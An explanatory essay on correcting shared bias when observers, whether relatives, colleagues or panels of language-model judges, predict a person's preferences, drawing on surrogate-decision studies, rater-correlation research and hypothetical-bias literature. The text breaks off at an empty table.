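# Correcting observers' ratings of a person's preferences with that person's own choices

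## Predicting what someone else would choose

Preference prediction is the task of judging what another person or agent would choose. Relatives do it for a patient who can no longer speak, managers do it when they plan a rota, and product designers do it for their customers. The person or agent whose choices are being predicted is the *target*. The people who make the predictions, or the language models that now sometimes replace them, are the *observers* (or raters). A common procedure is to average ratings from several observers. This tends to cancel mistakes they make independently but not mistakes they share, and observers with the same employer, culture or values can easily share mistakes. Shared mistakes can be corrected by collecting a small number of actual choices from the target, comparing them with what the observers predicted, and using the difference to adjust the remaining predictions.

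Suppose Ana's employer wants to know how she would respond to 2,000 possible offers, such as a year in the Oslo branch, a Saturday shift at double pay, or a promotion that comes with a team to manage. That is too many to ask her about, so each of her twelve office colleagues estimates the probability that she would accept each offer. The mean of the 24,000 estimates is 0.60. Taken at face value, that means Ana would accept about 1,200 of the offers. Whether the employer should believe this depends on what the colleagues based their estimates on.

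### What a rating contains

Write r_ij for the rating that observer j gives to option i. Then

r_ij = t_i + c_i + b_j + e_ij

The term t_i is the target's own valuation of option i, on the same scale as the ratings. For Ana, it is the true probability that she would accept the offer. The *shared bias*, c_i, is the amount by which the observers as a group overrate or underrate option i. It can differ between options but is the same for every observer, so it has no subscript j. The *individual bias*, b_j, is specific to observer j and is the same for every option. For example, some people give high numbers throughout. The term e_ij is random error in observer j's rating of option i on a particular occasion, such as from misreading a line.

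Suppose the true probability that Ana would accept the year in Oslo is 0.20, and her colleagues as a group overrate it by 0.30. One of them, Ben, usually rates 0.05 below the others, and on this offer he happens to err upward by 0.02. He writes down 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.47, and the employer sees only that total.

The border between c_i and b_j needs a convention. If all twelve colleagues rate everything 0.10 too high, one could book that as twelve individual biases or as one shared bias. The natural choice is to let the individual biases average to zero across the pool of possible observers, so that anything common to all of them counts as shared. Averaging over many observers then shrinks b_j and e_ij towards zero and leaves t_i + c_i, a sum that the ratings alone cannot take apart. (Adding the terms is also only an approximation on a probability scale. Nobody can overrate an offer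 that Ana is certain to accept, because ratings stop at 1.)

Where would a shared bias come from? An observer has a *model of the target*, that is, beliefs about what Ana likes, fears and needs. An observer also has *values* of their own, including opinions about what Ana ought to do. Both can end up in the same number. A simple way to write the mixture is

r_ij = (1 − w) m_ij + w v_ij + noise

where m_ij is what observer j believes about the target's valuation of option i, v_ij is observer j's own valuation of it, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the observer's own valuation gets. Average this over the observers, subtract t_i, and the shared bias comes out as

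c_i = (1 − w)(m̄_i − t_i) + w(v̄_i − t_i)

with bars for averages over observers. In the Oslo case, let the colleagues believe on average that Ana would accept with probability 0.30, let 0.80 be the average probability that they would go themselves, and let w be 0.4. Their mean rating is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.50, which is 0.30 too high. Only 0.06 of that comes from a mistaken model of Ana. The other 0.24 comes from the colleagues' own wish to live in Oslo. Psychologists call this use of one's own preferences to predict another's *projection*. Telling the colleagues more about Ana could repair the 0.06 and would leave the 0.24 where it is.

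### How accurate are people who know the target well?

The richest evidence on such errors comes from medicine. When a patient loses the capacity to decide about treatment, doctors commonly turn to a surrogate, usually a spouse or another close relative. Under the *substituted judgment* standard, the surrogate should try to decide as the patient would have, which in the terms above means reporting t_i and holding w at zero. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) describes this standard as a way of respecting the patient's former autonomy.

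Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate chose correctly, so they test pairs while the patient is still competent. The patient says which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, the surrogate predicts those answers, and the researchers count the matches. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, searched the medical literature for every published study of this kind and found 16, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked them than when they served as next of kin, and having already talked about treatment did not improve accuracy.

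Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, put surrogates' accuracy in such studies at 54% to 68%, compared with 50% for blind guessing between accepting and refusing. But 50% is too low a baseline when most patients want the same thing. Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, used data on 2,750 married couples from a long-running Wisconsin survey, most of them in their sixties. Both partners said whether, with a serious illness and very low chances of survival, they would want to continue all treatment or stop anything that prolonged life. One version of the question described severe and constant pain with a clear mind, and the other described little pain but a limited ability to speak, walk or recognise people. One partner in each couple also predicted the other's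 answers.

Husbands and wives correctly predicted their spouses' choices in 74.1% of cases for the pain scenario and 87.0% for the cognitive one. Moorman and colleagues calculate that chance alone would have produced agreement of 68.8% and 85.5%, because people so often said "stop". Predicting "stop" for everyone would have been more accurate than the husbands and wives were in both scenarios, since 79.9% of the predicted spouses wanted treatment stopped in the pain scenario and 92.5% in the cognitive one.

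*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) also found frequent errors in the answers that 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over gave about their partners' preferences in 2019 and 2020. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% identified their partner's preference exactly. The low figures are partly due to the format, because many questions had four possible answers. But even when asked whether their partner would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, 27.3% answered wrongly, and 41.8% were wrong about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner. More than 80% felt that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Yet those who claimed to know their partner's general wishes very well got only about 0.7 more answers out of 11 exactly right than those who said they knew little. So an employer who kept only the estimates of Ana's most confident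 colleagues would not have eliminated the errors.

### Whose preferences the predictions resemble

Studies of projection suggest that surrogates with low scores are not just guessing, but erring toward their own preferences. If they were only guessing, their errors would fall in no particular direction, and asking more relatives would help.

Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, asked surrogates to predict what another person would want and to say what they would want for themselves in the same scenario. In one study, 60 college students made predictions for a parent. In another, 361 elderly outpatients took part with surrogates they had chosen. In both studies, the surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's.

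In *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, Marks and Arkes (2008) examined only cases in which the surrogate of a seriously ill patient had wrongly predicted the patient's preference. There were 144 such pairs on whether to attempt resuscitation and 294 on whether to extend life or relieve pain. The wrong prediction matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient in 62.5% of the resuscitation errors and 88.4% of the others. With two possible answers, perhaps half of the wrong predictions would match by chance, so the 62.5% is fairly weak evidence and the 88.4% is strong.

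The statistical model that Moorman and colleagues fitted to their data on couples is the closest thing in this literature to the mixture equation. It treats a prediction as one coefficient times the predictor's own underlying preference, plus another coefficient times the spouse's underlying preference, plus error. (The underlying preference is what a person's answers to the two scenarios have in common.) People's own underlying preference correlated at 0.85 with what they said they wanted for themselves and at 0.74 with what they said their spouse wanted. So a person's answer about the spouse was nearly as good a guide to that person's own wishes as the answer they gave about themselves. A model with the two coefficients set equal fitted better than one that left them free, which suggests that predictors weighted the two preferences equally. This does not quite support Moorman and colleagues'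 conclusion that the predictions depended more on the predictor's preferences than on the spouse's. Equal weighting is still a serious error, because the instructions call for predictors to give their own preferences no weight.

The observer's "own values" need careful definition, because an observer can answer the wrong question in several ways. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, distinguish what the other person would do, what the other person should do, what the surrogate wants to happen, and what the surrogate would do in the other's place. They asked 153 British adults in relationships to consider a burdensome treatment whose chance of success fell in steps from 90% to 10%. Participants chose for themselves, chose on behalf of their partner, and predicted what the partner would choose. On average,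 the predictions did not differ detectably from the participants' own choices. But when choosing for the partner, participants would accept treatment at a chance of success 6.7 percentage points lower than they would for themselves, and 4.8 points lower than they predicted the partner would.

Batteux and colleagues did not ask the partners themselves, so their data cannot show who was right, and equal averages do not prove that each individual projected. The difference between predicting someone's choice and choosing for them still matters when a question is vague. If the employer asks "Is this offer right for Ana?", her colleagues may well report what they think is good for her, which would bias their ratings. Asking what she would accept might avoid that bias.

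Wording will not fix everything, because some observers reject the task. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult and asked what they thought of an algorithm that would predict the patient's choice from the choices of similar patients. Five said they would not use it. They had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, so a prediction of the patient's choice was no use to them. They may have known very well what the patient would choose, but their decisions don't show whether they did.

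The model has its own weaknesses. A 2025 systematic review, *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, covers 13 empirical studies of how families and doctors work out what these patients would have wanted. Families and doctors rely on the patient's past statements, though they sometimes argue that even a written directive does not apply to the present situation. Where the patient said nothing, surrogates reason from life history and personality, for instance that he "would not have been able to deal with illness or disability". The surrogate's own view of illness and disability can easily influence such an inference.

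### Why projection is often right

Fagerlin and colleagues also found that surrogates who predicted their own preference were right more often than those who predicted the opposite, even though most of the errors came from projection. Both can be true because surrogates project so often. Suppose that 80 of 100 predictions follow the surrogate's own view and 20 go against it. If 60 of the 80 and 10 of the 20 are right, projection is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for going against one's own view, but it still accounts for 20 of the 30 errors. Projection's large share of the errors is therefore not a reason for observers to stop projecting.

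Projecting one's own preference onto someone else succeeds because people tend to want similar things. Let s be the probability that observer and target want the same thing on a yes-or-no question. An observer who knows nothing else about the target is right with probability s if they predict their own preference and 1 − s if they predict the opposite, so projection is the better strategy whenever s is above one half. An observer who knows more about the target should then predict the opposite only if that evidence is more than s/(1 − s) times as likely when the two differ as when they agree.

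In the Wisconsin couples, s was 0.708 for the pain scenario and 0.871 for the cognitive one, so evidence that a spouse would choose differently would need a likelihood ratio above about 2.4 in the first case and nearly 7 in the second to justify predicting a difference. Few remarks in everyday conversation are that informative. If the predictors had simply given their own answers, they would have scored about 71% and 87%, compared with the 74% and 87% they achieved. Moorman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hoch (1987) on predictions unrelated to health, in which a substantial minority of people would have done better if they had assumed similarity and ignored everything else.

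This complicates the separation of values from model. A wife who answers with her own preference may have failed to set it aside, or she may have sensibly reasoned that after forty years of marriage it is the best evidence she has of what her spouse would choose. Moorman and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The size of the error is the same either way, because it depends on how much the two people's preferences differ.

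Ana may be less like her colleagues than spouses are like each other, since spouses choose each other and share a life, while she and her colleagues share an office. If she is the only one of the thirteen with a sick father nearby, or the only one who dislikes managing people, each colleague who projects will push the estimate the same way. The medical studies cannot show how large that effect would be, because they pair each patient with one surrogate and so cannot separate the error that other relatives would share from the error that is the surrogate's own. They do establish that surrogates project their own preferences onto patients. When the people projecting disagree among themselves, their projection mostly enters the individual terms and cancels out in the average, but when they agree with one another and not with the target, it enters c_i.

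### Anchors

To estimate c_i, someone has to ask the target. An *anchor* is an option for which we have both the observers' ratings and the target's own choice or self-report. Suppose Ana turns down the Oslo offer. Her answer counts as 0 and the colleagues' mean rating was 0.50, so the gap is −0.50. One gap is weak evidence, because Ana would refuse such an offer half the time even if the colleagues' rating were exactly right. Averaging the gaps over many anchors reduces the effect of chance and gives an estimate of how far off the colleagues are, which the employer can use to correct their ratings of offers Ana never saw. Even a few answers from the target can be quite informative. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, some of a patient's answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments and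 had it predict the rest. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 used the answers as examples to infer the patient's tastes. Anchors can also serve that purpose, but their main use is to measure the observers' error.

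## Why adding raters does not remove a bias they share

Instead of questioning Ana, the employer could ask the hundreds of employees who know her slightly, or have a language model estimate her answer to every offer for very little money. Extra raters make the average more stable, but if they share the colleagues' error, the average will still be wrong.

### Two explanations for the same ratings

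Take the rating equation, choose any number d_i for each option, add it to t_i and subtract it from c_i:

r_ij = t_i + c_i + b_j + e_ij

r_ij = (t_i + d_i) + (c_i − d_i) + b_j + e_ij

The second line describes a target who values option i more highly by d_i, and observers whose shared bias is lower by the same amount. Every rating stays the same, however many observers there are, so the ratings fit both descriptions equally well. Statisticians say that the sum of t_i and c_i is *identified* from such data, but the separate values are not.

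Ana's colleagues gave the Oslo offer a mean rating of 0.50. That mean is equally consistent with a true probability of 0.20 and a shared bias of 0.30, a true probability of 0.50 and no shared bias, or a true probability of 0.70 and a shared bias of −0.20. Suppose the individual biases and random errors together have a standard deviation of 0.12. The usual 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.43 to 0.57 with twelve colleagues, and from 0.493 to 0.507 with 1,200. The second interval is a tenth as wide but still far from Ana's true probability of 0.20.

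An assumption about the size of the bias helps a little. Suppose the employer believes in advance that t_i and c_i are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.20. An unlimited number of raters would reveal t_i + c_i exactly, which would reduce the employer's uncertainty about t_i from 0.20 to 0.14, but no further. The ratings could not confirm the assumption, because they show only how much the sum varies from offer to offer, not how much of that variation is bias.

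Someone who overlooks shared bias can become very confident for no good reason. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, studied this problem in quality control, where a company checks a label by asking reviewers one after another. Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being right, and the company thinks that reviewers approve right labels 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. Each approval then multiplies the odds by four, and five approvals in a row raise the probability to 99.9%. But suppose the label marks the longer of two answers as better, and all the reviewers like long answers. They may then approve it 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so their approvals carry no information and the probability should stay at 50%. Yang, Liwang and colleagues call this *aliasing* and prove that updating as if the reviewers were independent can produce arbitrarily high confidence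 in a wrong label.

### Comparing each rater with the others

One common repair is to look for raters who are out of line with the rest. Akrami and Gamper (2022), in *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction*, did this with listeners who rated the quality of speech recordings from 1 to 5. For each listener, they computed the average gap between that listener's ratings and the mean rating that other listeners gave the same recordings. They then subtracted this gap from all of the listener's ratings. In terms of the rating equation, the gap on a single recording is

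r_ij − (mean of the others' ratings of i) = b_j − (mean of the others' individual biases) + noise

Because both t_i and c_i have dropped out, the method works without anyone knowing a recording's true quality, but it cannot detect a bias that all the listeners share.

Akrami and Gamper tried the correction on 29,294 recordings with at least ten ratings each. It brought most listeners' ratings closer to the mean rating of a separate group. They call these results preliminary. The separate group would share any bias common to listeners in general, so the test could not have exposed it.

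The correction would achieve even less in Ana's office, where all twelve colleagues rate all 2,000 offers. The twelve estimated biases then add up to exactly zero, so subtracting them doesn't change any offer's mean rating. The correction is more useful for the speech recordings because different listeners heard different recordings, and a recording could get a low mean just because its listeners were harsh.

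### How many independent raters a panel is worth

The *effective number of raters* measures how much precision a panel loses when its members make similar errors. Suppose that each rater's errors have variance σ² across the options, and that the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The average of J raters then has an error variance of

σ² (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

The average of n independent raters would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

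effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the effective number of raters is J. If ρ is positive, the effective number approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows and never exceeds it. When some pairs of raters have more strongly correlated errors than others, ρ is the mean correlation over all pairs. The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s to account for people in the same neighbourhood giving similar answers.

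In the rating equation, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from c_i. Suppose that, across offers, the colleagues' shared bias has a standard deviation of 0.20 and their random errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. Then ρ = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0625) = 0.39. The twelve colleagues count as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.39) = 2.3 independent raters, and adding more colleagues like them could not raise that number above 2.6.

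The formula misses a shared bias that is the same for every option, because a correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together from one option to the next. If all twelve colleagues rated every offer 0.10 too high and otherwise erred independently, ρ would be zero and the effective number of raters would be twelve, but the mean would still be 0.10 too high.

### Panels of language-model judges

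Developers often use panels of language models to judge text, and several researchers measured ρ for such panels in 2026. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, 100 people had already answered the same question, and a model made an error when it disagreed with their majority answer. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same mean correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6.

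The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent votes scored about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. On two similar datasets the panel was equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges, and the best single judge beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Using models from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were nearly as correlated as those of models from the same company.

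People may do better, as Kohli estimates that ten of the human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. But this estimate comes from drawing answers independently from the pool of 100, so it leaves out any bias specific to a group, such as one office.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used a task closer to preference prediction, in which the judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt. They made ten judges by instructing each of five small open models in two different ways. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with a reference choice for each pair, the mean error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three much more capable models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right on 91% to 93% of a 400-pair subset. They made few errors, but these were largely the same ones. Their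 error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges.

Hossain and colleagues also show that a higher effective number of judges does not guarantee a more accurate panel. The three capable models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven judges that counted as 3.8 independent ones. In another experiment, on a different dataset, they altered up to 20% of the reference labels so that judges who were sensitive to the order of the answers would be wrong together. The majority vote became less reliable, yet the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the panel's effective number from 3.4 to 6.0.

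Shared errors can also distort a significance test. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether the ten judges favoured the reference answers. In one category of prompts, 28% of the samples gave a significant result only when the test counted each vote as a separate observation. Ana's employer would make the same mistake by treating the 24,000 estimates as independent evidence.

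Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a larger panel of 32 models on the three sentence-pair tasks that Kohli had used. Measured against the majority label, the 32 counted as 1.97 to 2.23 independent judges, no more than the nine had. When Li and colleagues compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of the human answers, the panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn people, depending on the task. It reached at least 94% of what an unlimited number of similar models could achieve. Their formula for the panel's error includes a separate term for its average deviation over all items, which is the constant bias that a correlation misses.

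Asking one model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors in the same model's repeated judgments on a benchmark of paired answers. One small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

These correlations all depend on reference labels, because nobody can tell whether two judges erred together without knowing the right answer. Two colleagues who both give Oslo 0.8 and the Saturday shift 0.2 may both be right or both be wrong. Ana's own choices are the reference here, so computing ρ for her colleagues already requires anchors.

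The published values of ρ cannot be used for Ana's colleagues either, because the judges in these studies were trying to match a majority of strangers or a benchmark's answer key, not one person's preferences. Among her colleagues, ρ could be higher, since they share an employer and perhaps a wish to live in Oslo, or lower, since each of them knows her from different occasions.

### Corrections that use none of the target's choices

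Some methods try to correct shared errors without any known answers. Ratings alone cannot separate t_i from c_i, so each method has to add either another kind of data or an assumption about what shared errors look like.

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017, adds data by asking each person to predict how many of the others will give the same answer. It picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly think it is. Suppose that 65% say yes, and that people predict on average that 78% will. Then "no" gets 35% of the answers when people expected 22%, so it wins. This happens because those who know the right answer also know that many others don't.

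*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out the rule for two possible states of the world. Let *a* be the share of people who say "no" when "no" is true, and *b* the share who say "no" when "yes" is true, where *a* > *b*. People who are unsure which is true will predict a share of "no" answers between *a* and *b*. If "no" is true, the actual share is *a*, which is higher than the average prediction.

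So the rule assumes that people's answers depend on the truth and that people have a good idea of how. To correct a majority's mistake, it needs a minority who know the truth and know that most others don't. Suppose Ana would refuse Oslo because her father is ill, and nobody at work knows. All twelve colleagues say that she would accept, and each predicts that 90% of the others will say the same. "Accept" is then more common than predicted, so the rule wrongly picks it. If two colleagues had known about her father, answered "refuse" and still predicted 90% for "accept", only 83% would have answered "accept", and the rule would have picked "refuse".

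Ai and colleagues adapted this idea to language models in 2025 by replacing the predictions with statistics on how one judge's answers vary with another's. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that this version assumes the judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. It therefore assumes that the judges share no bias.

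Balasubramanian and colleagues instead model the dependence between judges who vote yes or no. For each possible true answer, their model has a number h_j for judge j's tendency to vote yes and a number W_jk for the tendency of judges j and k to vote yes together. The probability of a set of votes x_1, ..., x_J is proportional to

exp( Σ h_j x_j + Σ W_jk x_j x_k )

where x_j is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the second sum runs over pairs of judges. (This is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets.) An iterative procedure estimates these numbers together with the true answer to every item, using only the votes.

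Suppose that when the true answer is yes, nearly all judges vote yes on 70% of items and nearly all vote no on the other 30%. When the true answer is no, the votes are scattered, with a modest majority for no. Each judge is right more often than not. A rule that treats the judges as independent takes a near-unanimous "no" as overwhelming evidence for no, so it gets 30% of the yes items wrong no matter how many judges vote. A rule that accounts for the dependence treats near-unanimity in either direction as a sign of yes, and its error rate goes to zero as the panel grows. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. The 1/ρ limit therefore applies only to averaging, and other methods could learn more from correlated votes.

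With six language models as judges, the method was right 90% of the time about whether a passage answers a question, versus 80% for a plain majority vote. It was right 79% of the time about whether a comment is toxic, versus 69% for the majority vote, and 68% of the time about whether a summary is correct, versus 60%.

These gains depend on shared mistakes producing a different pattern of votes from correct answers. If Ana's colleagues agree on offers they would love just as they agree on offers she would love, the votes give the model no way to distinguish them. Correcting for correlation can also make results worse when the pattern is hard to estimate. Kohli weighted judges by the correlations between their errors, estimated from reference labels. This closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one dataset and did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

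*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats shared bias as a hidden factor. It assumes that judges' scores depend on both the quality of a text and *confounders*, such as the text's length. The version for numerical scores starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the scores of each pair of judges vary together once the other judges' scores are taken into account. It splits this inverse into a sparse matrix, for direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank matrix, for the influence of a few hidden factors. Each factor has a *loading* for every judge, which measures how strongly it affects that judge's score. *CARE* takes the factor behind the most shared variation to be quality, and weights the judges by their loadings on it.

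They prove that enough data will recover the factors if the loadings of different factors are orthogonal (roughly, if the factors affect the judges in clearly different patterns). But the proof does not show which factor is quality. Assuming that it is the strongest one worked well on some datasets and badly on others. This version had a lower average error than simple averaging on all six datasets with numerical scores, but it was less accurate than averaging on three of the six datasets with yes-or-no or pairwise judgments. It did worst on SHP, a collection of human preferences between pairs of answers, where it was right 54.3% of the time and averaging was right 63.4% of the time. A second version, which relies on groups of judges that are independent given the hidden factors, reached 69.5% there. Without reference labels, a user would not have known which version to trust.

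Ana's colleagues could break both assumptions. If they all give their own wishes the same weight w, their beliefs about Ana and their own wishes have the same pattern of loadings, and the two factors merge into one. If the weights differ enough to tell the factors apart, the stronger factor may be the colleagues' own wishes. Suppose w is around 0.4, and that across the offers the colleagues' beliefs about Ana have a standard deviation of 0.10 and their own wishes one of 0.30. These contribute 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 to the variation in the ratings, so the method would keep the colleagues' wishes and discard their beliefs about Ana. When the strongest factor may not be quality, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of anchors rated by people to choose the factor.

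## Collecting the target's own choices

Collecting more ratings from Ana's colleagues would not reveal a bias they all share, so the employer has to ask Ana herself about some of the 2,000 offers. Suppose she is willing to answer for a hundred of them. Whether her answers can correct the ratings of the other 1,900 depends mostly on how the employer asks, which offers it picks, and whether the colleagues find out what she said.

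### The next choice or the preference behind it

Whether Ana would accept an offer is a different question from whether she wants it, because the first is about her next choice and the second is about the preference behind it. The answers usually match, but Ana might agree to a Saturday shift because her manager is standing at her desk, and regret it later. An employer who needs to fill the rota should predict her choice, while one who wants to keep her from resigning should predict her preference.

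So far t_i has stood for the probability that Ana would accept an offer. If the employer cares about her preference rather than her choice, it should ask the colleagues how much she would want each offer. It should also treat her choices as imperfect evidence, since they can contain both random errors and systematic mistakes. If the colleagues rate what Ana wants while the anchors record what she agreed to under pressure, the correction will count the effect of the pressure as the colleagues' error. The employer should also specify the circumstances of the choice, such as a written offer with a week to reply.

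### Choices with consequences

An anchor can be a choice with consequences, a hypothetical choice, a self-report or a past record. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, rank such data by how realistic the setting is, using drivers' route choices as an example. The least realistic setting is an online survey about imaginary trips. Next come a driving simulator with real tolls, trips that drivers make in their own cars on instruction, and routes that drivers report or knowingly record. The most realistic data come from phone networks and cover people who do not know they are being studied. But more realistic settings usually give researchers less control, and Haghani and colleagues expect measurement error to be smallest in the survey and largest in the phone data.

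A choice with consequences is the most direct evidence of what Ana would do, but the employer can't send her on every posting she accepts. Instead, it can tell her that it will pick one of her hundred answers at random and act on it. Any answer might be the one that counts, so she has a reason to give each one honestly. *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions* (Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2015) used this method with people who decided whether to buy items at 25 or 75 cents.

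Another method gets more information from each question. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) describe the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. A buyer states the most they would pay, and the seller draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the buyer must buy at that price. Ana's employer would reverse the procedure. She names the lowest bonus for which she would work a Saturday, say 120 euros, and the employer draws a bonus at random. If the draw is at least 120 euros, she works the shift for the drawn amount. Otherwise she stays at home.

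Her figure affects whether she works but not how much she is paid, so she gains nothing by exaggerating it. If she claimed 150 euros and the draw was 135, she would lose a shift she wanted. Her one answer also shows whether she would work at every other bonus.

### Hypothetical choices

Hypothetical questions are much cheaper, and for a choice like spending a year in Oslo they may be the only practical kind. Their drawback is *hypothetical bias*, the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice has real consequences. Most of the evidence on this bias is about how much people would pay for something.

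List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about 3 on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, were stricter and included only studies that measured hypothetical and actual payments by the same method and in money. This left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. A few extreme cases, one with a ratio above 25, account for much of the difference.

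Later reviews give different estimates of the overstatement. Schmidt and Bijmolt covered 77 studies of consumer goods and found an average of 21%. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed 131 studies of many kinds of goods, and an Ohio State University press release put the overall gap in their data at almost twofold. The type of good may explain part of the difference, since List and Gallet and some of Murphy and colleagues' regressions found less bias for private goods than for public ones such as environmental protection. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest regression, the bias also grows with the stated amount, with a predicted ratio of 1.84 when people say they would pay about $7 and 2.59 when they say about $27.

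Any such overstatement biases the corrected mean by the same amount. Suppose Ana would really accept 35% of the offers but says she would accept 45%. Her colleagues' mean rating is 0.60, so the average gap on the anchors is −0.15 when it should be −0.25. The corrected mean is then 0.45, which is 0.10 too high, and asking her more hypothetical questions would not fix this.

The bias may be smaller for Ana than these figures suggest, because many of the offers concern what she would accept payment for, not what she would pay. List and Gallet had reported that hypothetical bias was worse for questions of this kind. When Murphy and colleagues rechecked the data, they found that this result depended on two extreme values from one study, which had used different methods for the hypothetical and real questions. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, found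 that most studies of what people would accept showed no hypothetical bias, or less than is usual in studies of what people would pay. Their own field experiment, on the price people would accept for a container of honey, found no significant difference between real and hypothetical answers. That result may not apply to much larger sacrifices, such as giving up a year at home.

If the employer only wants to know which offers Ana prefers, the bias that matters is the bias in comparisons between offers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, shows that the average bias in hypothetical choices is a poor guide to the bias in such comparisons. In one experiment that he reanalysed, people were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a yoghurt when they did not have to pay for it, yet the estimated effect of showing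 the shop in virtual reality did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical choices. By contrast, in a 2024 vaccination study that he cites, an incentive based on donations reduced people's stated willingness to get vaccinated but raised actual vaccination. Hypothetical anchors could therefore give the wrong answer about whether a signing bonus makes Ana more likely to accept, even if her average answer was about right.

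Researchers have tried to remove hypothetical bias by changing the questions. *Cheap talk* is a short script that warns people about the bias before they answer. Penn and Hu (2018) found in a review that it helped. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined twelve articles that tested such scripts and published the wording, and only three found a clear reduction. Researchers also ask people how certain they are and count an uncertain "yes" as a "no". Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, report strong evidence that this can remove the bias entirely or overcorrect for it.

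I would therefore

ask Ana about some of the offers in both ways, so that the real answers show how far the hypothetical ones are off. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, developed methods for combining the two kinds of data.

### Self-reports and past records

A self-report is Ana's own rating of an offer, for example 7 out of 10. It can show how strongly she feels, which a yes or no cannot, and it suits an employer who is more interested in what she prefers than in what she will choose next. But a 7 does not mean she would accept with probability 0.7. Some people give a 7 to anything they do not dislike. Before subtracting self-reports from the colleagues' ratings, the employer has to put both on the same scale.

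Past records such as Ana's personnel file seem to avoid these problems because they show what she chose when her choices had real consequences, but some of those choices may date from before her father fell ill. Relying on Ana's memory introduces other errors. Haghani and colleagues warn that people forget past choices and describe them in ways that make themselves look good. The larger problem is that nobody chose the offers in the file at random.

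### Why the anchors need a random draw

Suppose half of the 2,000 offers would keep Ana in her home town and the other half are postings and trips. Her file contains 100 past offers of the same kinds.

| | Home town | Postings and trips |
|---|---|---|
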